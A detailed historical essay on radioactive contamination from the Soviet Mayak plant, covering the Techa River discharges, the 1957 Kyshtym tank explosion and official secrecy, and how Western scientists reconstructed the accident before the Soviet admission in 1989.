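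Nobody measured the radioactivity of the river water until 5 July 1951, more than two years after the discharges began. The worst readings came from Metlino, a village of 1,200 people 7 km downstream. *Radioactive Contamination at Chelyabinsk-65, Russia* (Cochran, Norris and Suokko, 1993) reports 5 roentgens an hour in places on the river bank, enough to give a person about 50 milligrays in an hour. It reports 10 to 15 microroentgens an hour in the village streets, which is no more than the natural background in many cities. Kosenko's figure for the streets in late 1952 is about a thousand times higher, so one of the sources has probably confused microroentgens with milliroentgens.

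The plant began diverting its waste to Lake Karachay, a small lake on its own land, in the autumn of 1951. By then the villagers had already taken in most of the strontium and caesium they would ever get from the river, and short-lived radionuclides in the silt had given them much of their external dose. The authorities did not begin moving the people of Metlino until 1953, and took three years to finish. Moving ended people's exposure to the river, but the strontium already in their bones continued to irradiate them. By 1961 the authorities had moved about 7,500 people from some twenty villages, where average effective doses ranged from 35 to 1,700 mSv.

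Mayak's managers had once proposed resettling everyone along the river's 237 km. In March 1957 Dmitri Ilyin, head of the plant's external radiation monitoring service, advised against moving people from Muslyumovo, 78 km downstream, or anywhere below it. He cited new measurements of the water and sediment, and his advice would save at least 70 million roubles. The ministry agreed. The average effective dose at Muslyumovo was about 240 mSv, and most residents left only around 2010, when the Russian government paid them enough to buy other homes.

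### The tank explosion of 29 September 1957

The most radioactive waste went into stainless-steel tanks in a concrete trench about 8 metres deep. Radioactive decay heated the liquid, so water had to flow around each tank to cool it. According to Cochran and colleagues, some of the instruments broke, and the radiation in the trench was too strong for anyone to repair them. As the liquid evaporated, the tanks grew lighter and floated upwards, breaking the seals on their pipes and contaminating the cooling water. The plant could not treat enough of this water, so the operators began to cool the tanks only intermittently.

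The cooling in one tank then stopped completely. The water boiled off and left 70 to 80 tonnes of dry waste, including sodium nitrate and sodium acetate, which together behave much like gunpowder. At about 3 pm on 29 September a technician saw yellow smoke and suspected an electrical fault. Four men in gas masks went down, found the wiring in order and the corridor extremely hot, switched on the ventilation and came back up. At about 4.20 pm the salts, now at about 350 °C, exploded with the force of 70 to 100 tonnes of TNT and threw off the concrete lid. The explosion was chemical and involved no nuclear chain reaction.

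The waste tank explosion released about 740 PBq. About 90 per cent fell close to the tank, while about 74 PBq rose a kilometre into the air and drifted north-east. Within eleven hours the plume had formed the East Urals Radioactive Trace, a strip of contaminated land about 300 km long. Cerium-144 and the isotope it decays into made up two-thirds of the activity, and zirconium-95 and niobium-95 another quarter. Strontium-90 accounted for only about 2 PBq, but after a few years it was the main source of the remaining dose. There was little caesium because the plant had already extracted most of it from the waste.

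People in the path of the plume breathed in the dust, were exposed to gamma rays from the ground and ate contaminated food. The autumn grain was lying in the open or under poor cover. Later, strontium passed from the soil into grass and milk. About 270,000 people lived where strontium-90 deposits exceeded 3.7 kilobecquerels per square metre, roughly double the level from worldwide weapons fallout. About 10,000 of them lived where deposits were more than twenty times that level, and the government eventually moved about 10,200 people.

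Soldiers and officials evacuated about 1,100 people from the nearest villages within 7 to 14 days. The other evacuations began after eight months and continued until the summer of 1959. Kosenko reports that the early evacuation cut people's doses to a fifteenth of what they would have been, while the later ones prevented only 6 to 24 per cent of the dose. Zirconium-95 has a half-life of 64 days, so only about 7 per cent of it was left after eight months.

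The clean-up also exposed many workers to radiation. Of these, 5,029, or about 15 per cent, were Mayak employees. At least 20,000 were military construction troops, and Kosenko found no record of their doses. Many went into the reserves as soon as they had finished, and the fate of 92 per cent of them is unknown. Local officials also sent schoolchildren from the village of Tatarskaya Karabolka to pull down contaminated houses. In 2003 a court in the plant's town recognized the survivors as clean-up workers.

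### Dust from Lake Karachay in 1967

Lake Karachay was a shallow bog of about 45 hectares with no outlet, which made it seem a safer place for waste than a river. A dry winter exposed part of the bed, and between 10 April and 15 May 1967, wind carried the dried sediment up to 75 km, partly onto land that the 1957 plume had already contaminated. About 41,500 people lived in the affected area. Caesium-137 was the main radionuclide, with about a third as much strontium-90. Standring and colleagues give average external doses of 13 mSv for the 4,800 people nearest the lake and 7 mSv for those farther away. The plant filled in the shallows over the next few years.

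Estimates of the dust's radioactivity differ by about a factor of ten. Standring and colleagues give 22 TBq, but *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth* gives about 200 TBq. The published deposits fit the higher figure better. They show at least 11 kilobecquerels of caesium per square metre over 1,800 square kilometres. That minimum would total about 20 TBq of caesium alone, and parts of the area received up to nineteen times as much.

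### What officials measured and what they told people

Mayak's workers lived in Chelyabinsk-40, a closed city now called Ozyorsk. Soviet maps did not show the site until 1989, so the 1957 accident was named after Kyshtym, the nearest town on the map.

A dosimetry service at the Mayak plant gave workers film badges. *Mayak Health Report* (Standring, Dowdall and Mehli, 2008) puts their average external dose at the first reactor at 936 mSv in 1949. The plant therefore had people who could measure radiation two years before anyone tested the river. The plant acted much faster after the 1957 explosion, and surveyors had readings along 105 km of the trace by the next morning. The following table compares what officials knew with what they told residents.

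| Period | What officials knew | What they told residents |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1951 | The Techa, its banks and the village gardens were dangerously contaminated | Nothing; the survey teams hid their instruments under ponchos |
| 1952 to 1954 | Strontium in Metlino's pond had been at least 2,000 times the permitted level in 1951 | The water carried brucellosis, or the plant had released acids and alkalis |
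| 1955 | Mayak's management regarded resettlement as the only effective protection | Collective farms needed to expand |
| October 1957 | The radiation in the nearest villages made them unfit to live in | They had to leave, for no stated reason; a newspaper explained the glow in the sky as northern lights |
| 1958 and 1959 | Local food exceeded even the relaxed limits set after the accident | They must not drink from the wells, for no stated reason |

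Secrecy made the protective measures less effective. The authorities classified the orders against using the river, so other Soviet organizations did not follow them. In 1953 collective farms laid pipes to irrigate thousands of hectares from the Techa, and a drilling enterprise built a new settlement for about 1,600 people on its banks. An inspector sent to check the supply of clean water found upstream villages where nobody knew that the river was contaminated or that they needed wells. Officials in the atomic administration proposed adding something harmless but repellent to the water so that people would stop drinking it, but the health ministry refused.

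People who moved had to sign agreements not to disclose where they had lived or why they had left, which kept them from seeking redress. They still learned or guessed a good deal. In 1958 evacuees wrote to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, that an accident in Chelyabinsk-40 had subjected them to "nuclear poisoning", but they had no measurements and could not get any.

The villagers' medical records were secret too. Local medical staff, who knew nothing about the radiation, diagnosed brucellosis, hepatitis or anaemia, and wrote the same causes on death certificates. From the mid-1950s, specialists who did know diagnosed 1,159 cases of chronic radiation sickness, a Soviet term for illness from months or years of exposure. Its symptoms were weakness, headaches, bone pain and low blood counts. The villagers also had brucellosis, worms and chronic infections, which can cause similar symptoms.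 In 1959 a Soviet review committee found that doctors had made many of the radiation sickness diagnoses without good grounds. Nobody could settle individual cases, because there were no medical examinations from before 1949 and no early dose measurements. Half of the 27,000 people later registered along the river had never had a check-up.

Soviet biologists published research on how strontium moved through soil, plants, fish and mammals in the 1957 trace. They left out the location and often wrote as if researchers had spread the radioactivity for an experiment. Foreign readers later used these papers to infer what had happened. In 1968 the government turned the most contaminated part of the trace into a nature reserve, which gave it an ordinary-looking reason to keep people out.

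The Soviet government told the outside world nothing about the explosion at Mayak. Soviet scientists sat on UNSCEAR while it finished its first report, which went to the Secretary-General less than nine months after the explosion and did not mention Mayak. *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025) dates the release of information to the period of openness after the 1986 Chernobyl accident.

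### How many people died

Doctors who examined the villagers evacuated after the 1957 explosion found no radiation sickness, although about a fifth had low blood counts. Kosenko puts the average dose in the first villages to leave at 0.52 Sv, and the study of teeth gives external doses of 0.65 to 1.3 Gy. Cochran and colleagues cite 2.5 to 6.5 Sv as the range of doses that would kill half of those exposed. Popular accounts often claim that at least 200 people died of radiation sickness after the explosion, but they seldom give names or medical records, and the estimated doses do not support the claim for the villagers.

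The doctors examined people after the move and would have missed anyone who had died before it, so their findings do not show that nobody died. Iran Khaerzamanov, who lived in one of these villages, recalled fifty years later that his ten-month-old daughter had been in the garden when a dark cloud passed over, and had died of diarrhoea within days. He said many other small children had died too. Without records from the time, nobody can now establish what caused these deaths. Deaths among the construction troops are even harder to rule out, because the troops' doses and later health are mostly unknown.

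Standring and colleagues give a collective dose of 1,300 man Sv for the people who moved away and 4,500 man Sv for those who stayed on the trace. Radiation-protection planners often assume a 5 per cent risk of fatal cancer per sievert, which would give about 290 cancer deaths over many decades. This estimate is rough because most of the collective dose consists of small individual doses, averaging less than 20 mSv, at which the risk is uncertain. It also has no bearing on claims about radiation sickness, which kills within weeks or months. The 270,000 people whom some accounts list as casualties were the residents of the trace, most of whom received low doses.

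### Hanford and Windscale

The United States and Britain also hid releases from their plutonium plants. The Hanford site in Washington State, which Soviet designers apparently used as their model, began separating plutonium in December 1944. Its stacks released about 27 PBq of iodine-131, mostly by the end of 1947. The iodine settled on pasture and reached children through milk. Hanford's staff measured it on vegetation outside the site and kept the results secret.

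One release, the Green Run, was a deliberate experiment at Hanford on the night of 2 December 1949. The US Air Force wanted to learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants from the gases they gave off. Operators dissolved about a tonne of fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, instead of the usual three months or so. The extra ten weeks would have allowed more than 99 per cent of the iodine-131 to decay. The operators also left off the equipment that normally removed iodine. About 0.3 PBq of iodine-131 escaped, and the weather spread it in a way the planners had not expected, over nearby towns whose residents had been given no warning.

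The government kept these releases secret for 36 years. In February 1986, after pressure from local journalists and citizens' groups, the Department of Energy released about 19,000 pages of Hanford records. They revealed the routine releases and the Green Run, whose military purpose became clear only over the next few years.

On 10 October 1957, eleven days after the Kyshtym explosion, workers at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, found uranium fuel burning inside one of the site's two air-cooled reactors. The authorities announced the accident while it was still under way, and within days banned milk from farms over about 500 square kilometres because of iodine-131. The Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority's *The Kyshtym accident, 29th September 1957* (2007) counts both Kyshtym and Windscale among the first major accidents to spread radioactivity beyond a nuclear site.

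British officials did not announce that the smoke from the 1957 Windscale fire contained polonium-210 as well as iodine. The reactor had been making polonium from bismuth for the devices that start the chain reaction in a bomb, so mentioning it would have revealed something about weapon design. Later estimates put the release at about 42 TBq of polonium, against some 1,800 TBq of iodine. The omission was serious because polonium emits alpha particles and is far more dangerous per becquerel when inhaled. It drew public attention only in 1983, when John Urquhart, a British researcher, pointed out in *New Scientist* that the official assessment of the fire's health effects had left polonium out. The National Radiological Protection Board, which had written the assessment, then added it.

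As foreign secretary in 1955, Harold Macmillan had wanted a UN committee to collate national reports. In November 1957, when he was prime minister, he published a summary of the official inquiry but held back the full report, partly because he feared its criticisms would damage his effort to restore nuclear co-operation with the United States. The government released the full report in January 1988.

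Much more radioactivity spread from Mayak than from the Green Run or Windscale. The 1957 plume alone carried about 250 times the activity of the Green Run's iodine and about 40 times that of the iodine from Windscale. These ratios are only a rough guide to harm, because the radionuclides differed. Hanford's total iodine release was closer in size, at about a quarter of the activity that entered the Techa.

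The American government hid Hanford's releases for almost as long as the Soviet government hid its discharges into the Techa River. But the public had known since August 1945 that Hanford existed and what it made, so local people knew which agency to press for records, and a free press could take up their case. At Windscale the public knew about the accident from the start, but not about everything that had escaped. In the Urals the government concealed the plant, the discharges and the explosion, and it moved nearly 18,000 people without telling them why.

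## What outsiders worked out before the Soviet Union admitted the accident

In April 1958, within seven months of the explosion, the Danish newspaper *Berlingske Tidende* cited diplomatic sources in Moscow as saying that a "catastrophic accident" had raised fallout over the Soviet Union and its neighbours. The newspaper linked the accident to the nuclear tests that the Soviet government had suspended the month before. In 1959 an Austrian newspaper reported a serious accident at a Soviet atomic plant, and a 1962 review of nuclear incidents listed an unconfirmed "major reactor incident". *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster* (Soran and Stillman, 1982) collected all three reports, none of which mentioned stored waste.

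### What the intelligence files contained

The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had been gathering accounts from travellers and émigrés. In November 1977 it released some of them to Critical Mass, an American citizens' group that campaigned on nuclear safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* reproduces several. They compare with the later record as follows:

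| Date of report | What informants said | What later records show |
|---|---|---|
| May 1958 | An accidental atomic explosion had killed several score people in Chelyabinsk province that spring | The province was right; the explosion was chemical and came the previous September |
| March 1959 | After an accident at Kasli in the winter of 1957, food shops in Kamensk-Uralsky closed until new supplies arrived by train and lorry | Kasli is close to Mayak, and the plume drifted towards Kamensk-Uralsky |
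| August 1959 | An accident had contaminated the soil, and the authorities had resettled several places | Right |
| February 1961 | The Techa was highly radioactive by 1954, the government had burned down villages, and an explosion wrecked part of the Kyshtym plant in March 1958 | Right about the river and the villages; the date was about six months late |

The informants agreed on the region and broadly on the resettlement, but not on the date or what had exploded. Many were repeating what others had told them. The files also held much weaker material. According to The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified documents, one report described a Soviet film of a 20-megatonne bomb destroying a city built for the purpose, with only its underground railway surviving.

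American U-2 aircraft photographed the Urals too, until 1 May 1960, when Soviet missiles brought one down near Sverdlovsk, a little over 100 km north of Mayak. Photographs could show reservoirs, canals and empty villages, but not radioactivity. Analysts also had to know where to look. In December 1976 CIA imagery analysts searched for a nuclear waste burial ground near Blagoveshchensk, a town west of the Urals, and found none. They had apparently chosen the town because a magazine article had just named it.

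### Medvedev's reconstruction

In November 1976, Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet geneticist living in exile in London, published an article in *New Scientist* about Soviet dissidents. In it he mentioned that buried nuclear waste had overheated and erupted in 1958, killing hundreds of people. Sir John Hill, head of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, dismissed this as science fiction.

In December Lev Tumerman, a biophysicist who had emigrated to Israel, gave his own account. He had driven from Chelyabinsk to Sverdlovsk in 1960 or 1961 and passed a sign telling drivers not to stop for the next 20 or 30 km. He saw the chimneys of destroyed houses on both sides of the road, but no people, crops or herds. He later told Soran and Stillman which parts he had seen and which he had only heard. Local people had told him about an explosion at a military plant near Kyshtym, but nobody knew what kind.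 The place he described was more than 300 km from Blagoveshchensk, and Medvedev changed his location for the accident to match.

Medvedev set out his evidence in a second article in June 1977 and in a book, *Nuclear Disaster in the Urals*, in 1979. His argument ran roughly like this:

1. Soviet biologists would want to study a large contaminated area once they had one. Medvedev also believed that the accident had frightened the government into supporting radiation biology, so the papers would start to appear a few years later.
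2. He found more than a hundred papers about strontium-90 and caesium-137 in plants, fish, deer and other animals. Their authors described land or lakes that had received a single experimental dose of radioactivity, and almost never said where.
3. The areas were too big for an experiment. Two of the lakes covered 4.5 and 11.3 square kilometres. One team had collected 21 deer, and a herd large enough to supply them would need about 260 square kilometres.
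4. The contamination was too strong. On land, the papers gave 0.2 to 3.4 millicuries of strontium-90 per square metre, roughly 4,000 to 70,000 times the level from weapons fallout. Researchers tracing how strontium moves through an ecosystem need far less, and at such doses the radiation itself starts to harm the organisms.
5. The species, taken together, pointed to the southern Urals. One paper also named Chelyabinsk province as the source of its animals.

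English translations of two of the lake studies had been available since 1965 and 1970, so UNSCEAR's scientists could have read them as easily as Medvedev did. But a paper on strontium in pike looks routine unless the reader already suspects an accident.

Medvedev went badly wrong when he tried to calculate the total. One paper reported 0.2 microcuries of strontium-90 per litre in a lake of perhaps 10 to 20 square kilometres. He assumed that the sediment and living things held about a thousand times as much as the water, and that the lake had collected its strontium from the surrounding land. He arrived at a billion curies for the lake and its catchment. A comparison with the world total from bomb tests shows how far off this was:

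- 1 billion curies = 37,000 PBq
- strontium-90 from all atmospheric tests = 604 PBq
- 37,000 ÷ 604 ≈ 61

One lake basin in the Urals would therefore have held about sixty times as much strontium as all the bomb tests had spread over the world.

### Why nuclear experts doubted a waste explosion

Medvedev's arithmetic gave specialists a good reason to distrust him, but many of them rejected his account of the accident because they thought stored waste could not explode.

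In January 1978, when a congressman had asked whether the CIA reports held lessons for American waste, Dale Myers, an under secretary at the US Department of Energy, replied that they gave no basis for blaming waste and that his department had been unable to conceive of a credible accident caused by exploding waste. He admitted that the department had no concrete information on Soviet practice in the late 1950s, and assumed that the Soviet Union had used modern steel tanks much as the United States did. In 1979 William Stratton and colleagues wrote in *Science* that a steam explosion in a tank was "not inconceivable but … most improbable" (quoted in Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters*, 2019).

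In making these judgements, the experts assumed working instruments and cooling, both of which Mayak's tank had lost. They knew a good deal about waste chemistry but had no information about how the operators ran this plant, so they relied on what they knew of their own country's practice.

### The Oak Ridge study

After Medvedev visited Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee in October 1977, Stanley Auerbach, who directed environmental research there, reexamined the Soviet papers with his colleagues. They published a first article in the spring of 1979, and on 24 May Auerbach presented it to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civil nuclear plants. The commission's *Another Perspective of the 1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979) contains the article and a transcript of the meeting.

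The Oak Ridge scientists accepted Medvedev's argument that nobody had contaminated such large areas on purpose. They had read at least 115 papers and found only one part of the Soviet Union with the right combination of trees, lakes and soils. They were more cautious about the size of the contaminated area. The estimate of 260 square kilometres, based on the deer, rested on the assumption that the biologists had shot only a sample of the herd. If the biologists had shot every deer, the area could have been about ten times smaller, so Auerbach's group concluded only that it was larger than 25 square kilometres.

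They also corrected the estimate for the lake. Water flowed out of it as well as in, and they thought the whole lake probably held about 20 times as much strontium as the water alone. This gave 100,000 to 1 million curies (3.7 to 37 PBq), at least a thousand times less than Medvedev's total.

Outsiders' best evidence about the cause was the ratio of strontium-90 to caesium-137. The two have similar half-lives, so in ordinary fission waste their activities stay roughly equal for decades. In the Soviet land studies, strontium exceeded caesium by about a hundred to one. A bomb or a reactor accident would have released both. Someone must have removed the caesium beforehand, or heat above about 400 °C must have driven it off during processing.

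The age of the waste came from cerium-144, which has a half-life of about 285 days. At the start of one lake study, its activity was ten times that of strontium-90. In untreated waste, the ratio falls with age:

| Age of waste | Cerium-144 activity for each unit of strontium-90 |
|---|---|
| 350 days | 14 |
| 500 days | 9.6 |
| 700 days | 5.7 |
| 1,800 days | 0.39 |

A ratio of ten therefore meant the waste was between one and two years old, whereas Medvedev had blamed waste that had been buried much longer. Auerbach's group thought the most likely source was a chemical separation plant or a store for its most radioactive waste. They listed several ways either could explode, including steam pressure, burning solvents, hydrogen, and the detonation of nitrate salts in a tank.

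Later records support most of this. Mayak had extracted the caesium, and the salts that exploded included sodium nitrate. The plume held 74 PBq, about two-thirds of it split equally between cerium-144 and the isotope it decays into. It therefore held about 25 PBq of cerium, compared with 2 PBq of strontium. This ratio of about twelve to one is close to the ten to one in the lake study.

The commissioners wanted to know how independent the study was, and John Ahearne asked whether Auerbach had seen classified intelligence. Auerbach called it a very difficult question. He indicated that he knew such information existed, but said it had not changed what he was about to present. The information may have helped his group choose between explanations, but the ratios were in published papers, so other scientists could repeat the calculation.

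Auerbach also told the commissioners that Mayak might have been releasing waste for years, in addition to having one or even two accidents. The group's fuller report, *Analysis of the 1957-58 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach, 1979), drew on more than 150 papers. The group also compared Soviet maps from before and after the 1950s to see which villages had disappeared. A later version in *Science*, *Analysis of the 1957-1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach, 1980), estimated that the authorities had resettled people from an area of between 100 and 1,000 square kilometres. The group still did not claim to have proved that a single event was responsible.

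### The Los Alamos study

Diane Soran and Danny Stillman worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. They wrote their report at the request of the Department of Energy, which ran the American waste tanks. They agreed that the land east of Kyshtym was contaminated but blamed years of careless operation rather than a waste accident.

Some outsiders used Hanford as a guide because they believed Soviet designers had copied it. Hanford pumped water from the Columbia through its reactors and back into the river. If Mayak did the same with the Techa, any leaking fuel would have contaminated a far smaller river. They estimated that the Techa carried about 3 cubic metres a second, compared with an average of about 3,400 for the Columbia. Unnamed informants also described radioactive water leaving the plant and illness downstream in 1953 or 1954.

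Soran and Stillman then compared an American map based on Soviet surveys of 1936 to 1941 with one from 1973. The newer map showed dams, diversion canals and two large reservoirs where villages had stood. They interpreted these changes as an attempt to clean up after chronic pollution. They thought the government had moved the villagers away from the river and burned their houses to stop them returning, which would account for the ruined chimneys without an explosion.

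Tumerman had used the word "dead" for a landscape without villages, crops or animals. One proposed explanation was pollution from the plant's smokestack. The fumes contained nitrogen oxides, which form acid rain, and an informant said that grass and trees had died up to 20 km away. But Tumerman had described more than dead vegetation, and acid rain would not account for a sign telling drivers not to stop.

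The third part of their explanation was more speculative but in places very close to the truth. They proposed that the plant had poured liquid waste into a dry lake bed. As the water evaporated, radioactive salts would have stuck to the clay, and spring winds could have carried the dust away. They also considered a chemical explosion in the dried pond, if it contained ammonium nitrate and a flammable solvent. They therefore described an explosion of dried nitrate waste, even though they denied that a waste accident had contaminated the area. Their disagreement with Medvedev was partly about wording, because they took him to mean a nuclear detonation.

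They did not address the missing caesium, which was the strongest evidence in the Oak Ridge work. By their own account, both caesium and strontium would have collected at the bottom of the pond, so the dust should have contained both.

The Soviet government admitted in June 1989 that a waste tank had exploded. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident* gives official figures of about 400 square miles (roughly 1,000 square kilometres) contaminated and 10,000 people evacuated. According to Russian reports collected in Johnston's Archive's *Database of radiological incidents and related events*, 1,060 square kilometres of land were taken out of farming in 1958. Together with the records of the Techa and Lake Karachay, these disclosures settle most of the dispute.

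| Claim | Made by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Overheated waste exploded | Medvedev | Right, but in a cooled steel tank, not a burial ground |
| The waste was one to two years old and had lost its caesium | Oak Ridge | Caesium confirmed; the age fits the plume's cerium |
| The government resettled 100 to 1,000 square kilometres | Trabalka and colleagues | Close to the official figure at the upper end |
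| Routine discharges contaminated the Techa | Soran and Stillman | Right, but mainly with waste from the chemical plant, not reactor cooling water |
| Wind spread dust from an open waste lake | Soran and Stillman | Happened at Lake Karachay in 1967, too late to explain what Tumerman saw |
| No waste accident caused the contaminated zone | Soran and Stillman | Wrong |

Soran and Stillman deserve some credit for drawing attention to Mayak's discharges into the Techa River. Most of the public argument was about the explosion, but the discharges had begun eight years earlier and given some villagers higher doses. Soran and Stillman were wrong, however, to treat the discharges as an alternative to the explosion, since both had happened.

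### Why agencies that knew something did not publish it

NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster* reports that Critical Mass accused the CIA of hiding its knowledge of the accident for nearly twenty years. The CIA held reports from 1958 onwards, and Myers wrote that his department had known about the accident for some time before the release, but the reasons for the silence are harder to document.

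In its letter to Critical Mass, the CIA listed eleven of its own documents that it was releasing with deletions and fifteen that it was withholding entirely. Its legal grounds were national security classification, the protection of intelligence sources and methods, and personal privacy. Because the CIA gave these grounds for refusing a request in 1977, we cannot infer from them whether anyone had considered publishing in 1958 or 1961.

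A panel of nuclear advisers had suggested publishing an unclassified account of the accident to correct exaggerated press stories. CIA officials advised the director against it in a memorandum of 20 October 1978, *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident*. They worried that the agency might "get caught in the middle" of the intense American debate over nuclear power and waste storage, and they saw little pressure to release anything.

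This is good evidence that domestic controversy mattered in 1978, but weak evidence for the popular claim that the CIA had kept quiet since the 1950s to protect the nuclear industry, which hardly existed in 1958. Other motives are plausible for the early years. Publication might have exposed informants inside the Soviet Union, shown how much Washington knew about Soviet plutonium production, or drawn attention to Hanford, whose own releases were still secret. These motives are conjecture, as is any account of why British officials said nothing.

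The CIA's account might not have been accurate anyway. In the same memorandum, its officials referred to a "nuclear reactor accident" and called an explosion in a waste store "a scientifically incredible event". Auerbach's group used published papers to rule out a reactor accident a few months later. The agency's raw reports would have been more useful to outsiders than its conclusion, since they pointed to the right province and to the evacuations.

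Doubts about the accident lasted into the 1980s. In February 1980, The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia's 'Three Mile Island'?* reported that Western intelligence and nuclear agencies knew of the explosion, but that some experts still questioned it. In 1978, an American delegation had shown Soviet officials a *New York Times* article on the accident, but the officials replied that they knew nothing about it and dealt only with peaceful power stations.

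### How much outsiders could measure from published papers

By 1980 a careful reader in the West could place the contamination within one province and estimate the area of resettled land to within a factor of ten. The amount released was much harder to work out, because most of it had fallen inside the closed zone and Soviet biologists had mostly measured long-lived radionuclides, years later, in places where they were allowed to work. Even for strontium-90, the entire Oak Ridge range of 3.7 to 37 PBq was above the 2 PBq that the plume had carried away from the plant.

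Nobody abroad could calculate a villager's dose, because strontium levels in the soil did not show how long each family had stayed, and only Soviet officials had the evacuation lists and early radiation readings.

Estimates of the number of dead ranged from several score to hundreds, all based on rumour. Auerbach's group checked census figures for the region's cities and found no visible effect on their growth. This check was too coarse to be conclusive, because about three million people lived in Chelyabinsk province in 1959 and even the removal of 10,000 villagers affected only about a third of one per cent of them.

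## Soviet disclosure and the revision of UNSCEAR's reports, 1986 to 2008

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine. Fallout reached other countries within days, and at a meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet scientists gave an account of the accident. The government kept silent about radioactive contamination in the Urals for almost three more years. After it admitted the 1957 Kyshtym explosion, Soviet and Russian scientists began to publish figures that UNSCEAR could use. UNSCEAR's 2000 report gave collective doses for both the Techa River and the Kyshtym accident.

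### The order in which the records came out

UNSCEAR's *Sources and Effects of Ionizing Radiation* (2011) traces how information about Chernobyl emerged. The Committee judged the report of the 1986 Vienna meeting limited but essentially correct. In May 1989, scientists learned much more about the scale of the consequences at an additional meeting held during UNSCEAR's annual session.

A month after that session, the Soviet government admitted that an earlier accident had happened in the Urals. *Nuclear accidents in the former Soviet Union*, a study by the US military's Armed Forces Radiobiology Research Institute, dates this first official admission to June 1989.

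| Date | Event | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| August 1986 | Soviet scientists report to a review meeting in Vienna | Chernobyl |
| May 1988 | A conference in Kiev confirms that some children received high thyroid doses | Chernobyl |
| June 1989 | The government admits the waste-tank explosion | Urals |
| October 1989 | The government formally asks for an international assessment | Chernobyl |
| November 1989 | Soviet specialists present technical papers at a symposium in Vienna | Urals |
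| November 1991 | The government declares a national disaster emergency | Urals |
| Early 1990s | Figures for the Techa discharges appear in print | Urals |
| 1994 | A scientific journal publishes an issue on the Southern Urals | Urals |

Boris Nikipelov, a deputy minister in the ministry that ran Mayak, wrote November's main technical paper with colleagues. UNSCEAR later cited its figure of 23,000 square kilometres for the contaminated area. The official statement in June had given about 1,000.

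Both figures can be right, because the June figure seems to cover only the more heavily contaminated land. But newspaper readers in June could not have known about the wider area, where 27 times as many people had lived.

The June announcement was about the explosion, and records of the discharges into the Techa river came out more slowly. According to Norway's radiation safety authority (DSA 2008), confirmation of Mayak's releases was published in the early 1990s. *Russian/Soviet Nuclear Warhead Production* (1993), an American working paper, gave daily averages for the Techa discharges, including a drop to 26 curies a day in 1952. In a 1994 issue of *Science of the Total Environment* on the Southern Urals, Marina Degteva and two colleagues described how they were reconstructing the villagers' doses.

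It is not clear why Soviet officials disclosed the explosion before the discharges into the Techa. Foreigners had been asking about an explosion since 1976 but had shown much less interest in the river. The discharges may also have been harder to admit because the plant had made them deliberately for seven years, whereas the explosion was an accident.

### Whether the 1986 report had already revealed Kyshtym

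The Norwegian environmental group Bellona (2017) claims that the Soviet government included details of the Kyshtym accident in a 1986 report to the United Nations on Chernobyl. If so, UNSCEAR would have had an official account of Kyshtym three years earlier than is usually thought.

The evidence for 1989 is much stronger. American newspapers treated the June 1989 statement as Moscow's first acknowledgement of the accident, and the Armed Forces Radiobiology Research Institute called it that. Bellona quotes no passage from the 1986 report and gives no reference. Its article also gets other details wrong. It says the tank exploded in the early morning after an uncontrolled reaction in uranium and plutonium, but the explosion was chemical and happened in the afternoon. It also says the Soviet Union expelled Medvedev for writing about the accident, but he was already living in London.

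The mistake may have an innocent explanation. Soviet biologists had been publishing research on the Urals trace for about twenty years without saying where it was, and this research was the country's best evidence on how strontium behaves in farmland. The 1986 report on Chernobyl may well have drawn on it, which would have put data from the Urals into the report without disclosing the accident. Unless a quotation from the 1986 report shows otherwise, June 1989 is the better date for the disclosure.

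### Why Chernobyl fallout was detected abroad

On 28 April 1986, instruments at the Forsmark nuclear power station in Sweden detected radioactivity that had not come from the plant. The Soviet government announced the Chernobyl accident that evening. Bennett, Bouville and colleagues report in *Chernobyl Accident* that traces of the fallout were measurable in every country of the northern hemisphere. About 45,000 square kilometres across nine countries outside the Soviet Union had more than 37 kilobecquerels of caesium-137 per square metre, with Sweden and Finland accounting for about half of this area.

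The 1957 plume did not spread in this way, for three physical reasons:

- **Composition.** Chernobyl released about 1,760 PBq of iodine-131 and 85 PBq of caesium-137. Both evaporate easily in a fire and travel long distances. The waste at Mayak was old enough for its iodine to have decayed, and the plant had removed most of the caesium. Caesium-137 made up 0.036 per cent of the 74 PBq in the plume, or about 0.03 PBq, some 3,000 times less than at Chernobyl.
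- **Duration.** The Chernobyl reactor released radioactive material for about ten days, while the wind changed direction. Mayak's tank exploded once, and the cloud settled within hours.
- **Location.** The 1957 plume drifted north-east, away from Europe and deeper into Soviet territory.

Measurements abroad also helped correct what the Soviet Union disclosed about Chernobyl. In August 1986 its scientists estimated, mainly from deposits inside the country, that about 13 per cent of the reactor's caesium-137 had escaped. Later estimates that included fallout elsewhere put the release at 85 PBq of the about 260 PBq in the core, or roughly a third. No foreign deposits could have exposed an underestimate of this size for the Urals.

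But foreign instruments could not measure the dose a child in a Belarusian village had received from local milk. Scientists abroad needed Soviet thyroid measurements for that, and two years passed before the Kiev conference confirmed the high doses. The International Chernobyl Project, which began in 1990 at the Soviet government's request, gave outside experts much better access. The IAEA, which published the project's findings, said that project teams obtained and examined vast quantities of data.

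Some of the disclosed data were doubtful. In the Soviet registry of clean-up workers, the average dose fell from 0.17 Sv in 1986 to 0.015 Sv in 1989. Bennett and colleagues found it difficult to judge whether these records were valid. Organizations had used different dosimeters without checking them against one another. Many recorded doses were very close to the permitted limit, and many were round numbers such as 0.1 or 0.2 Sv. Both patterns would appear if supervisors had sometimes written down a convenient dose instead of a measured one.

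By 2008, estimates of the doses from Chernobyl no longer depended much on estimates of how much radioactive material the reactor had released. UNSCEAR roughly halved its release figure for the elements that do not evaporate easily, but this did not change the dose estimates, because scientists had based them on direct measurements of people and the environment. Nobody had measured the water in the Techa River for the first two years, so scientists had to calculate doses there from estimated releases.

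### What made disclosure possible

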